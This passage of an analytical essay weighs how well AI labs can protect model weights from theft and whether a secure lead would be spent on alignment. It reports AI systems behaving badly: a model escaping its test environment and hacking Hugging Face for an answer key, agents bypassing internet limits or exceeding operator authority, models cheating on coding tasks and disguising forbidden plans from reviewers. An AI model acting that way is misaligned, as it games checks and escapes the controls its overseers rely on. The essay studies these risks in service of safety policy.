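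The lack of a publicly known theft means either that weights are hard to steal or that thieves have taken them without the public finding out. It is stronger evidence against theft if a theft would probably have become public. Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 40 per cent chance that a government has stolen a frontier model. Hearing of no theft should lower their estimate to about 6 per cent if nine in ten such thefts would have become public by now, but only to 33 per cent if one in four would have.

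One in four is probably closer to the truth than nine in ten, because a victim may never notice the theft. Brundage points out that a company that does notice can keep quiet without consequences. An intelligence agency that discovered the theft might also keep quiet to protect its sources.

Some evidence suggests that Chinese companies don't have the weights. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports the American agencies' warning about distillation, which a company would hardly need if it already had the models themselves. But a Chinese intelligence service could hold stolen weights without sharing them, because a sudden jump in the quality of Chinese models might reveal the theft.

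### Two break-ins by small teams

In July 2026 three researchers from Hacktron, a small security firm in India, broke into OpenAI under its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find and report flaws. CBS News (*3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*, 2026) and several other outlets covered the case that September. The team reached OpenAI's internal code less than 72 hours after finding the flaw, according to TechRadar's *White hat hackers breach OpenAI using Anthropic's Claude in under 72 hours*. An AI agent did most of the work, and the researchers spent only a few hours on it. The widely quoted cost of under $3,000 covers AI use for a two-month project on many companies, so the OpenAI part cost less.

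Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools, gaining access to employee accounts* describes how the team took over employees' accounts and submitted a harmless change to OpenAI's private code as proof. They say they then stopped, without studying or downloading the code. OpenAI fixed the problem within 14 hours of their report and paid them $6,500.

A system at SL2 should withstand an attack of roughly this size, so OpenAI's code was probably below SL2 that week. But RAND's scale measures how well weights are protected, and Hacktron did not try to take those. The team also used a special version of Claude for approved security researchers, which a criminal might not be able to get.

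Hacktron struggled for several sessions with Claude Opus 4.8, then succeeded within hours using Opus 5, which had just come out. A lab can therefore become less secure without changing anything, because the same attacker can get a better tool on the same budget. In 2024, RAND described attackers by how many people and how much money they had, and a small team can now do more with the same resources.

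Cathedral, an American startup founded by former staff of DOGE, the government's cost-cutting office, used AI agents to get into Anthropic's systems in under 12 hours. The Argentine news site Infobae, citing The Washington Post, reports that Cathedral reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and internal messages about Anthropic's most advanced models. Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had accessed a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems. It said nobody had reached its code, its model weights or customers' conversations with Claude, and that it had cut off Cathedral's access the same day.

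The 12-hour figure excludes some earlier work. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* reports that Cathedral's human researchers had already tried for a few days and failed. According to UA.News' *Cathedral startup gained access to Anthropic data in under 12 hours*, Anthropic says Cathedral spent several days on Anthropic's own software before turning to business tools made by other companies. This suggests that Anthropic's own systems were harder to break into than those tools.

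Both companies have financial reasons to slant their accounts. Cathedral sells AI security to the American government, so an alarming report can help it win business, while Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications and not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to a minimum. Alex Stamos, head of security at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings for the Post and thought Cathedral had found something big and that Anthropic could have done much better.

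Infobae argues that each lab is two companies, one that builds models under tight security and one that pays salaries and sells licences using ordinary business software. The distinction is useful, but Infobae goes too far in claiming that the tight security repelled the attacks. Hacktron chose to stop after reaching private code, and an attack that never targeted the weights cannot show that they are safe. The business side also holds information worth stealing. Staff messages about an unreleased model may contain algorithmic secrets, and salary records could help a foreign intelligence service decide whom to bribe.

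Anthropic's monitoring caught some of Cathedral's activity before Cathedral reported it. Hacktron's other targets did worse. The researchers knew of only one company, Shopify, that had noticed them, even though their tests repeatedly crashed parts of the companies' systems. A more careful attacker could easily go unnoticed.

Labs have also exposed information with no attacker involved. *What You Can Learn From Anthropic's No Good, Very Bad Week* (Shazhaev, 2026) describes how Anthropic left nearly 3,000 internal files open to the public in March 2026. Five days later it accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool.

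Outsiders may sometimes be able to use a model without copying its weights. The Slop News, citing Bloomberg, reports that members of an online group used Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview through a contractor's login. Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no sign of a breach in its own systems. If the report is right, Anthropic could end the group's access by closing the account, but that would not stop someone who had copied the weights.

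### Employees who already have access

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, could copy confidential files without breaking in. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that he copied more than 1,000 of them to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023, and was still working at Google that December, when he downloaded them to his own computer. The files described the chips, networks and software of Google's AI data centres. As far as the charges show, they did not include model weights.

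A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* announced that he had stolen the material to benefit the People's Republic of China. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that in August the judge threw out all seven espionage counts, finding too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. The trade-secret counts stand, but Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

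Since the August ruling, the Ding case is better evidence of how easily an employee can take secrets for a business of his own than of Chinese state espionage, which writers often cite it to show. In September the judge sentenced him to a year in prison less one day, which was still above the standard range of zero to six months. The risk of a recruit spending a year in prison would probably not deter a foreign intelligence service.

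In October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer and accused him of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The Straits Times' *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI engineer over covert recording device, DOJ says* reports that OpenAI found the device about two days after someone installed it. OpenAI said it had evidence that he planned to place more, but no indication that he had taken weights, code or customer data. No court has convicted him. The complaint does not detail what he might have wanted to do with any recordings, according to The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026).

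If the accusation is true, the case illustrates the RAND workshop's concern that a valuable method can leak through a conversation. Even perfect protection of the weights would not have stopped someone from recording a meeting. OpenAI found the device within days, though, whereas Ding's uploads to his own account went on for almost a year.

### What a government can add

After the Anthropic break-in, a senior American official said that if a new company could do this, the Chinese were potentially not far behind. This seems too comforting, since a large intelligence service has had the people and money for such an attack for years. In *The AI Security Landscape*, a talk from early 2025, Lahav and Nevo cite an estimate from people in the intelligence world that China directly employs over 100,000 hackers. Labs are mostly young companies whose products have to be on the internet, and even older,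 more experienced organisations such as Google, Microsoft and the NSA have suffered serious breaches or leaks.

States also have powers that no criminal group can buy. Nevo describes a Chinese law that requires anyone with a presence in the country to quickly report newly discovered software flaws to the government, which then passes them to its own hackers. The Chinese government can therefore know of more unpatched flaws than any single organisation could find.

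States may have attack methods that nobody else knows about. Electronic devices give off faint radio signals, and an attacker with the right equipment can use them to work out what a machine is processing. Most people learned of this in 1985, when the researcher Van Eck published it, but Nevo says that many governments had used the technique since the Second World War. He infers that states probably have other methods today that no defender has heard of. One old example cannot show how many such methods exist, but it explains why experts hesitate to promise that any list of measures will keep a state out.

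Hackers linked to the Chinese state have used AI in broad campaigns. CBS News' *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its Claude AI chatbot in cyberattacks* reports one that Anthropic detected in September 2025, which targeted roughly 30 organisations, though few of the attacks succeeded. In a larger campaign in 2026, hackers used the Chinese model DeepSeek and other tools against more than 200 organisations in 11 days. The security company CrowdStrike found they seriously compromised at least nine, including two American drug companies, several government bodies and three telecoms companies, according to press reports quoted in Hot Air's *Chinese Hackers Are Using Chinese AI Tools Now* (2026).

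That is a success rate of around one in 20, but these hackers spread their effort over many targets and had less than two weeks. A state that badly wanted one lab's weights could keep trying for years, and could use the telecoms companies it had already broken into to spy on the lab's staff.

### Whether a lab could keep a government out

Pessimists such as habryka think that attack beats defence for any system that is online or open to thousands of people, because an attacker needs to find only one gap that the defender has missed. *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, an Associated Press report carried by KIRO 7 in late 2026, gives this some support. It describes a joint test with American intelligence agencies. If highly secure government computers still have flaws that an AI model can find, a lab's computers probably do too.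 But the government can now repair these flaws, and a lab could test its own defences in the same way.

Brundage half-jokingly calls people who hold the pessimistic view "security doomers". He accepts most of their evidence, including Stuxnet, the attack that sabotaged Iran's heavily protected nuclear site at Natanz and reportedly cost around a billion dollars. But he thinks that most successful attacks exploit ordinary software or careless people, and that a lab could make its weights more like something in a deep vault, with a few narrow and well-understood ways in and out. Stealing weights would also require getting terabytes of data out past barriers built to stop that, whereas the Natanz attackers only had to get harmful software in.

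He also points to things people have protected successfully. Nobody has stolen a nuclear weapon and used it on a city, although many people would like to. The organisations that vouch for the identity of websites hold secret keys that billions of people rely on every day and that would be worth billions to a thief.

Neither comparison fits weights exactly. A secret key is small enough to stay inside one specialised device, whereas a large model has to run on many powerful chips at once. Brundage himself says that the hardware for keeping a running model encrypted does not yet work at full scale and has not been properly tested. The nuclear record supports both sides, because guards kept the bombs safe while spies copied the design. Weights are like the design because a thief only needs a copy, but they are also like the bomb because they are bulky and few people need access to them.

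The size of a model's weights protects them much more before release than after. Suppose, to use made-up numbers, that the weights fill two terabytes and the lab's researchers need 40 gigabytes of answers from the model each day. If the lab caps outgoing data at that amount, a thief using the whole allowance would need 50 days to get the weights out. If the model also serves the public and sends out four terabytes of answers a day, a thief who could disguise weights as answers would need only half a day. Brundage would also check that outgoing data has an approved form, which would make the disguise harder.

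Even if Ladish is right that securing weights needs no new science, the pessimists could still be right that labs won't do it. Engineers already know how to isolate a building and search the people who leave it, but a commercial lab might not put up with this. Brundage thinks no company could accept a measure that halved its speed or drove its researchers to a competitor.

The evidence best supports a middle position. A lab could probably protect an unreleased model for a limited time if a small staff used it on an isolated site. If a leading state made the theft a top priority, the lab probably could not protect a model that thousands of staff and millions of customers use every day. This is another reason to put the most effort into the months before release. Someone who thinks that even the isolated site would fail should spend the money on preparing for theft instead, for example by helping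 hospitals and power companies withstand attacks from a stolen model.

### What partial security achieves

Defences that cannot stop the strongest state may still stop everyone else. Suppose that in one year 20 criminal groups each have a 3 per cent chance of stealing a model, five middling states each have a 5 per cent chance, and one leading state has a 30 per cent chance. If these chances are independent, there is a 71 per cent chance that at least one of them steals the model. Defences that keep out the criminals lower this to 46 per cent, and defences that also keep out the middling states lower it to 30 per cent.

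Better defences can also force a leading state to use its scarce top-priority operations. RAND estimates that such a state can run only a handful of these a year. If each attempt on a lab has a 5 per cent chance of success, 20 ordinary attempts give the state a 64 per cent chance of getting the model. If the lab can defeat all the ordinary attempts and the state can spare only three top-priority ones with the same odds, its chance falls to 14 per cent, and it has to give up three other important targets.

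Brundage wants labs to make stealing a model cost much more than building an equivalent one. That would deter a thief who could build one, but a state without enough chips or skilled engineers might pay far more than the model cost to train. A state may also think a billion-dollar operation is worth the money if it expects the model to decide a war.

A later theft does less harm. In the earlier example, a lab kept a model to itself for six months, and a thief who took it two months after training had a seven-month head start over open models. If better security delays the theft by three months, the head start shrinks to four months, and the lab has three more months to fix the software flaws that the model could exploit.

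These benefits are smaller if several labs have models of similar quality. A thief who finds one lab too difficult can try another, so the difficulty of the theft depends largely on the lab with the weakest security. In early 2025 Brundage thought that no leading company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor. If that is still true, money spent at the best-protected lab may mostly shift the theft to another lab, and the same money would do more good at the worst-protected one.

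Partial security can also do harm if a lab overrates it. A company that wrongly believes its weights are safe from China may train a model it would otherwise have delayed, or fail to plan for theft. This is a reason to pay outsiders to attack the defences around the weights and report their findings to the government.

### What a thief can do with the file

Stealing a weapon's design does not always enable the thief to build it. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), the political scientists Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argue that weapons have become so complex that they are much harder to copy than they used to be. Germany quickly caught up with Britain's new Dreadnought battleship before the First World War, but China has struggled to match the American F-22 stealth fighter despite more favourable conditions for copying, including cyber espionage. They explain that much of the knowledge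 needed to build such an aircraft lies in the experience of its engineers and their organisations and is not written down.

Their argument applies well to what Ding took. A company that has Google's chip documents still has to find someone who can manufacture the chips and make thousands of them work together. The argument applies much less to weights, which are the finished product rather than instructions for making it. A thief with suitable computers can run a copied model and get the same answers as from the original, without understanding how it works.

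A thief does need some of this unwritten knowledge to get the best out of the model. Brundage notes that an AI system also includes tools and techniques that make the model work longer on a problem and give better answers. An experienced Chinese lab could supply much of this itself, but a criminal group might get noticeably worse results than the model's owner.

The thief needs more of it to build the next model, unless the stolen model can do much of the research itself. Gilli and Gilli's argument therefore weakens as models get better at engineering.

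Computing power limits what thieves can do with a stolen model, however skilled they are. Based on figures in 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, the United States could run 16 copies of the same model for every copy China ran if both countries used the same share of their chips. If China used half its computing power to run the stolen model and the United States used a tenth of its own, the American advantage would fall to about three to one.

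Chinese companies have also been losing access to rented chips elsewhere in Asia. Tom's Hardware reports in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that tighter American rules have allegedly led Z.ai to postpone releases, and that DeepSeek is rewriting its software to run on Chinese chips from Huawei. A thief who wanted to run a stolen American model on Chinese chips might have to do similar work, which would further delay its use.

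A shortage of chips would slow automated AI research far more than it would slow narrower uses, such as searching a few important networks for flaws or asking how to make a virus. People who fear those narrower uses therefore have little reason to be reassured by the American lead in computing power.

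## Whether alignment lacks knowledge or time

A leader with far more computing power than its rivals could stay ahead for months even after a theft. Those months improve safety only if the leader can use them to align its models better. If researchers know roughly what to do and need time to do it, a theft that shortens the lead by six months does serious harm. If nobody yet knows how to align a very capable model, six more months of the same research may achieve little, so losing them would do little harm.

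Opinions differ widely on how hard alignment is. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote in *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* that aligning AI systems of roughly human ability might be trivial or "fiendishly hard". He treated the danger that someone will deploy a dangerous system as a separate problem. Security reduces that danger however hard alignment is, but it helps alignment research only if researchers need more time.

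### Four views of the problem

Adrià Garriga-Alonso thinks alignment will probably take little effort. He quit his AI safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*. In *Alignment will happen by default. What’s next?* he argues that AI models already do what their developers want and get better at it as they become more capable, so existing tools "will probably suffice". He also cites an experiment in which clear instructions against misbehaviour reduced it almost to zero. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.5, however, the model cheated on 35 per cent of impossible coding tasks even when told not to, according to its system card (the developer's report on its tests of a new model).

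If Garriga-Alonso is right, careful developers can align their models without falling behind, and a thief who shortens their lead does little harm to alignment. Misuse is then the main reason to prevent theft, because an aligned model may still obey the thief. Someone who holds this view and fears biological weapons should rank security high and care most about keeping terrorists out.

Garriga-Alonso doesn't think misuse is "so bad", which would make security a low priority. But his list of the world's biggest remaining problems includes bioterrorism and the danger that one person rules forever, and the theft of a very capable model could make both worse. He also writes that data centre security isn't really a problem, but he is discussing ordinary software flaws there and doesn't consider a government trying to steal weights.

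Others think that alignment needs more work than companies now plan, and that months could make a real difference. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, sorts possible futures by how much time developers get for safety work:

| Plan | Who provides the time | Time for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years |
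| B | The American government | 1 to 3 years |
| C | The leading company, by spending its lead | 2 to 9 months |
| D | Nobody, but a small team inside the company gets some computing power | Very little |
| E | Nobody, and hardly anyone works on the problem | Almost none |

Greenblatt estimates that the risk of an AI takeover ranges from 7 per cent under Plan A to 75 per cent under Plan E. Time explains only part of that difference, because political support also grows from E to A. He thinks most effort should go into Plans C and D.

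Plan C depends heavily on security because a single theft of model weights could erase the company's lead of two to nine months, which is about as long as the lead closed models have over open ones. The company would then be left with something like Plan D. Someone who expects Plan C should rank security near the top, provided that the company would spend its lead on safety.

Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues want far more time than any company's lead could provide. Their scenario, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, recommends that the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. A six-month lead would provide only a twentieth of that time. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo thinks people will more likely than not lose control of AI if the present race continues, because progress would be too fast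 and the systems' work too complex for people to understand. On this view, an agreement between governments is the priority, and security matters mostly to the extent that it helps them reach and enforce one.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, puts more weight on companies' incentives. As Transformer reports, he thinks safe AI is possible but that companies won't build it without regulation, because they would have to make their systems "millions of times safer" to match the risk that people accept from nuclear reactors. Saying that safe AI is possible doesn't quite mean that researchers already know how to build it. But if competition stops companies from using methods they already have, regulation should come first, because better security would relieve the pressure from anyone who steals models but not from other labs that build their own.

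Security could still rank a close second, because a rule that slows American labs achieves less if a foreign rival can steal their models and continue development. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests that strong export controls on chips and very strong protection of weights might let the American government control frontier development through its own laws, at least in the short term.

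### What a theft costs in months

In an example on LessWrong, tlevin estimated how much time a theft might take away. Developer X, a company or country, has a model that can automate 90 per cent of AI research. X could reach superintelligence in two steps, each taking about four months at full speed. Its rival Y has a fifth of the computing power, so each step would take Y about 20 months once it had the same model. X is very unsure of this figure and thinks a step could take Y anywhere from 5 to 80 months. Without theft, Y would first need 12 to 24 months to build a comparable model.

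X plans for the worst case. According to tlevin, X fears that Y could finish in as little as 5 months if it has the model, or 17 months (12 + 5) if it doesn't. X itself needs 8 months, so after a theft it might lose even if it works at full speed.

This calculation mistakenly applies the range of 5 to 80 months to the two steps combined, when it is the range for one step. If the steps are fully correlated, so that both are equally fast, Y's earliest finish is 10 months with X's model and 22 without it. If the steps vary independently, these worst cases are later, because two unusually fast steps are less likely than one.

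The table compares the two versions. X's slack is the time between when X would finish at full speed and the earliest Y could finish. The last column shows how much of its computing power X could devote to safety and still finish at the same time as Y, assuming, as the example does, that halving the computing power doubles the time.

| Version | Does Y have X's model? | Y's earliest finish | X's slack | Computing power X can spare |
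|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | 5 months | −3 months | None |
| Original | No | 17 months | 9 months | 53% |
| Corrected | Yes | 10 months | 2 months | 20% |
| Corrected | No | 22 months | 14 months | 64% |

Security gains 12 months for X in both versions. The correction matters because it changes X's position after a theft. In the original version, X may already have lost, so it has a strong reason to skip precautions. In the corrected version, it can put a fifth of its computing power into safety and still win.

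Both versions describe X's fears. On the middle estimates, Y would need 40 months even with the stolen model, five times as long as X would. X is therefore under pressure mainly because it doesn't know how fast Y can work. Good intelligence about Y could relieve some of that pressure, even without better security.

How much safety the 12 months buy depends on which view of alignment is right. Here are some made-up risks of losing control of AI, using the corrected slack:

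| Belief about alignment | Risk with 2 months' slack | Risk with 14 months' slack |
|---|---|---|
| It is cheap | 3% | 2% |
| It needs months of extra work | 40% | 15% |
| It needs many years | 90% | 88% |
| Competition stops developers from using what they know | 40% | 15% if X uses the time, 40% if it doesn't |

On these numbers, the extra year lowers the risk by 25 percentage points if alignment needs months of work, but by only two if it needs many years. As tlevin points out, X could also use the year to negotiate. If the year raised the chance of an agreed halt by ten points, and a halt would cut the risk from 88 to 30 per cent, the overall risk would fall by about another six points. So even someone who expects no technical progress in a year has some reason to protect the lead.

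### How fast researchers can fix known failures

The best recent evidence that extra time improves safety comes from an August 2026 experiment at Anthropic. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave AI agents ten known failures to fix, such as deception, flattery and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards). For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods, tried them on a small model and built on one another's results. Each trial took about 30 minutes of training on one chip, and a search could last up to 48 hours. The team kept one test hidden from the agents to check that the improvements were genuine.

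The best methods improved the hidden test score for all ten failures and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. For seven of the failures, the team collected ideas from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours to develop them. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the safety gap on deception, compared with 20 per cent for the human researchers.

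This comparison favors the agents, because they could keep the best of roughly 150 methods, while the human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing the results. The fixes may also have made the models worse at following precise instructions. Scores on a test of this skill fell for all ten of the reported methods, by about 10 to 12 points for five of them. Each drop was within the margin of error, but chance alone is unlikely to explain drops in all ten. A company in a close race might refuse a fix that made its product worse, and extra months would not help if it refused.

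Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 try to align an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8, before most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours the early version reached 65 per cent on an alignment audit, against 72 per cent for the version that Anthropic released. This is closer to what a leader would have to do during its lead, which is to use one model to align a stronger one. But the two models were very close in ability, so the result is weak evidence about aligning a successor far more capable than its supervisor.

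For failures that a test can measure, then, a little time improves safety a good deal. But if agents can make this much progress in two days, a leader doesn't need a year to do the same. A long lead is worth having only if more time would also solve harder failures.

Chen and colleagues expect some failures to appear only when AI systems work for days. In a month, a lab could run about 1,440 half-hour trials one after another, but only ten three-day trials. More chips would let it run trials side by side, but researchers would still need to wait for one round of results before designing the next. A lead of several months could therefore matter much more for these failures than for the ten failures in the experiment. Chen and colleagues warn that alignment might then improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

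### What nobody can yet measure

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) calls the problem of aligning models smarter than people "scalable oversight". It is hard to test because people may not be able to tell whether such a model's work is good. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, argues in *Alignment is not solved* that alignment increasingly looks solvable. But he told Transformer that researchers are still working "on easy mode", because current models aren't really superhuman. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, his colleague Evan Hubinger calls most current models "pretty well aligned".

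Both men work for a company that sells these models, which gives them a reason to sound optimistic about current models and makes their doubts about future ones more convincing. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) similarly argues that models have become more aligned as they have become more capable, but not fast enough to match the rising stakes.

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows how a familiar failure can become more serious in a capable system. According to 80,000 Hours, an OpenAI model used previously unknown software flaws to break out of its test environment and hack the company in search of an answer key. Kokotajlo points out that people had already seen each part of this behaviour separately, and he expects future AI systems with longer-term goals to fail far more ambitiously.

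The model sought a good score in a way its developer had not intended. This resembles reward hacking, one of the ten failures that Chen and colleagues studied, but they studied it in a small model taking standard tests. A fix that works on the small model might not stop a far more capable one from breaking into another company. In an essay published since, OpenAI promises more work on alignment and calls for "extreme caution". The essay's author fears that no one is prepared for the consequences of continued rapid progress, which is hard to reconcile with the view that alignment already takes few resources. OpenAI also promises to hold back further scaling on its own when needed.

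Automated researchers may be less reliable on problems without a clear score. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the automated researcher re-ran the same model hoping for a luckier result, but in a few it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of these attempts became a reported method. On a problem where people can't easily judge the answer, cheating would be much harder to catch, and a lab could spend its whole lead on research that only looked good.

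A lab's plan may also need several things to go right. *We need breadth-first AI safety plans* lists eight conditions that Google's April 2025 safety plan depends on, and says the plan fails if any one of them fails. If each had an independent 90 per cent chance of holding, all eight would hold only 43 per cent of the time. More time would let Google test the conditions and look for alternatives to the ones that failed. It would help less if no alternative was known and finding one took a new idea.

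Researchers could find out more by building models with hidden flaws and giving some teams one month, and others six, to find and fix them. Such models, called model organisms, already exist. If the six-month teams did much better, even on flaws that no standard test could detect, a secure lead of several months would be more valuable. If both groups missed the same flaws, that would support the case for a much longer halt.

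### Why a halt may need secure weights

Someone who thinks that alignment needs many years, and so favours a halt, still has reason to care about security. A halt would remove the need to protect a lead, but governments would have to check that nobody was breaking the agreement, and stolen weights would make this harder. Suppose the United States and China agree to stop training larger models and to use existing ones only for approved work. If China has already stolen an American model, it could run the model at a hidden site to do AI research, and inspectors at the American data centre would not detect it.

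Scher and Thiergart face this problem when they consider how to monitor inference, because a monitor has to know about every running copy of a model. One approach they find promising is to use strong security to keep the weights inside a data centre and then watch that data centre closely. They list protecting the weights among the tasks that have to start early. Thiergart went on to co-lead the SL5 Task Force, and so has worked on both the agreement and the defences it would need.

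Security would also help countries test each other's models. Scher and Thiergart suggest running a model inside protected hardware that accepts only code both sides have approved and keeps each side's secrets from the other. The hardware could also check that the model being tested is the one its owner uses. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips are secure enough to withstand attacks by a well-resourced state.

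Some measures could serve both purposes. Scher and Thiergart propose limiting the data that can flow in and out of each small group of chips, to stop a country from secretly joining many groups into one large training run. A group of 128 chips could still send out text answers, but not the much larger amounts of data that shared training requires. Such a limit would also slow a thief trying to copy terabytes of weights.

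An agreement might not have to wait for SL5. Scher and Thiergart stress that physical access can often replace advanced technology. Inspectors can visit data centres, count chips and install cameras, and governments can interview staff and protect whistleblowers. But inspectors would need to enter the buildings that SL5 is meant to close off, so labs would have to design their security to allow inspections.

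Supporters of a halt and people who want to win the race may also disagree about what to protect. Kokotajlo's plan includes full transparency about research, according to 80,000 Hours. *Total research transparency would be nice* describes a world where research is open but nobody, including the researchers, can see the weights directly. Aschenbrenner, by contrast, thought protecting algorithmic secrets was more urgent than protecting weights. Publishing those algorithms would make it cheaper to train a powerful model in secret, so a halt with open research would need stricter monitoring of chips.

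Governments can send inspectors to data centres after they sign an agreement, but they can't recall weights stolen earlier. Someone who wants a halt in 2030 therefore has a reason to support better protection for weights now, even if they expect the extra months of lead to do almost nothing for alignment.

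## Whether a leader would spend a secure lead on safety

Better security can give the leading developer more time, but the developer decides how to use it. Optimists think a leader that no longer fears theft would slow down, because it could still finish first. Sceptics expect it to keep scaling as fast as it can, since a longer lead attracts customers and investors. Others fear that a company or government with a secure, secret lead would use it to seize power.

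Whether a leader would spend a secure lead on safety may depend on the leader. Several developers and the American government faced real tests in 2026, and their actions are better evidence than their earlier promises.

### What a careful leader would do

*Distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* summarises a draft plan by Greenblatt and a co-author for a company that has a lead of one to 12 months and is willing to give up a lot to avoid an AI takeover. At first, the company keeps improving its models without slowing down, until they are capable enough to take over AI research and safety research. It then stops making them more capable, spends most of its lead on making them trustworthy, and hands them the management of AI development. It saves some of the lead because the models will need time to build their successors carefully.

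The company waits because more capable models can do more safety research. Suppose today's models make that research twice as fast and next year's make it ten times as fast. A three-month pause would produce six months' worth of research now, or 30 months' worth next year. By waiting, the company accepts some risk that its models become hard to control before the pause begins.

Redwood Research's *Planning for extreme AI risks* gives similar advice to an imaginary developer called Magma. Until AI makes AI software research more than about three times faster, Magma should scale aggressively and spend most of its safety resources on preparation, including extreme security. A company that is racing today may therefore be following this plan, or it may never intend to stop, and outsiders cannot easily tell which until the time comes to stop.

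Greenblatt and his co-author expect real companies to do something much less reasonable than their plan. They think companies will scale past the point where they should stop, and will come to depend on AI systems without ever deciding to trust them. They think a takeover by misaligned AI might be the most likely outcome even if a company followed the plan. Greenblatt has also said the handover could be "janky" under Plan C, in which the leading company spends its lead.

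The roadmap also describes a case in which a leader could slow down without good security. If Chinese progress comes mostly from leaked American models and methods, slowing American progress would also slow China's, so America could slow down early and give up almost none of its lead. American companies would have to coordinate, or one of them would overtake the others. The approach would stop working once a stolen model could do AI research by itself.

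### A pledge that depends on the lead

Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set safety and security measures for each level of model capability. Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put the measures in place before its models reached the next level. Version 3.0 of the policy dropped this promise in February 2026. Anthropic blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to the news site Firstpost.

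Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, argues that if one careful developer pauses while the others continue, the least careful ones set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic admits that this has not happened yet.

Anthropic now promises to delay development in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at no more than about five times the cost, or if it comes with a doubling of the rate of AI progress that is plausibly due in large part to AI doing the research. If Anthropic has such a model or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. If all its competitors with such models can make that argument,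 Anthropic will match their precautions, delaying if necessary. It may also pause in other cases.

When Anthropic is in front, the promise lasts only while the company believes its lead is significant. The policy does not define "significant" in months. If Anthropic counted anything over three months as significant, an eight-month lead could require it to wait for up to five months. If a rival then stole the weights and cut the lead to two months, the obligation would end immediately. Better security would therefore keep this promise in force for longer, as the optimists hope.

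Secrecy at competing labs would have the opposite effect. Anthropic needs clear evidence that nobody else is close, and it will have less of that evidence if other labs hide their work well. As a result, a leader could be far ahead and still not be sure enough of its lead to stop.

According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word, and some concluded that no lab's safety promises are worth anything. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account by someone who had pushed for the change, replies that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy and had warned that it might if other developers made no similar promises. The account accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it could not back out. This defence is fair, but it means the old pledge never really bound the company. The new one doesn't either,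 because Anthropic's board can approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees.

### The pauses of 2026

Developers held back models or stopped training at least six times in 2026:

| When | What the developer held back | How long | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic: general release of Mythos | About 4 months | The model's hacking ability |
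| August | OpenAI: reinforcement learning for models it planned to release | 2 weeks | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face |
| August | Anthropic: riskier training environments and outside tests of hacking | Several weeks | Break-ins by its models at three organisations |
| September | OpenAI: most work with its most capable models | No end date announced | An agent that got round limits on internet access |
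| October | OpenAI: planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No new date announced | Internal tests in which the model exceeded its authority |
| November to January | Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | At least 6 weeks | A decision to improve security and alignment first |

In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI wrote that it ended its August pause for smaller reinforcement learning runs first and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Six days later, it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the model it had rated Critical for hacking.

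News organisations disagree about what caused OpenAI's September pause in training. The Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026), traced it to an agent in training that got past a filter and questioned an outside chatbot on 20 September. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, linked it to incidents over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in its new safeguards. It later said the pause had hurt its competitive position, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*.

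Days after that pause began, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The model had not reliably stayed within the limits its operators set.

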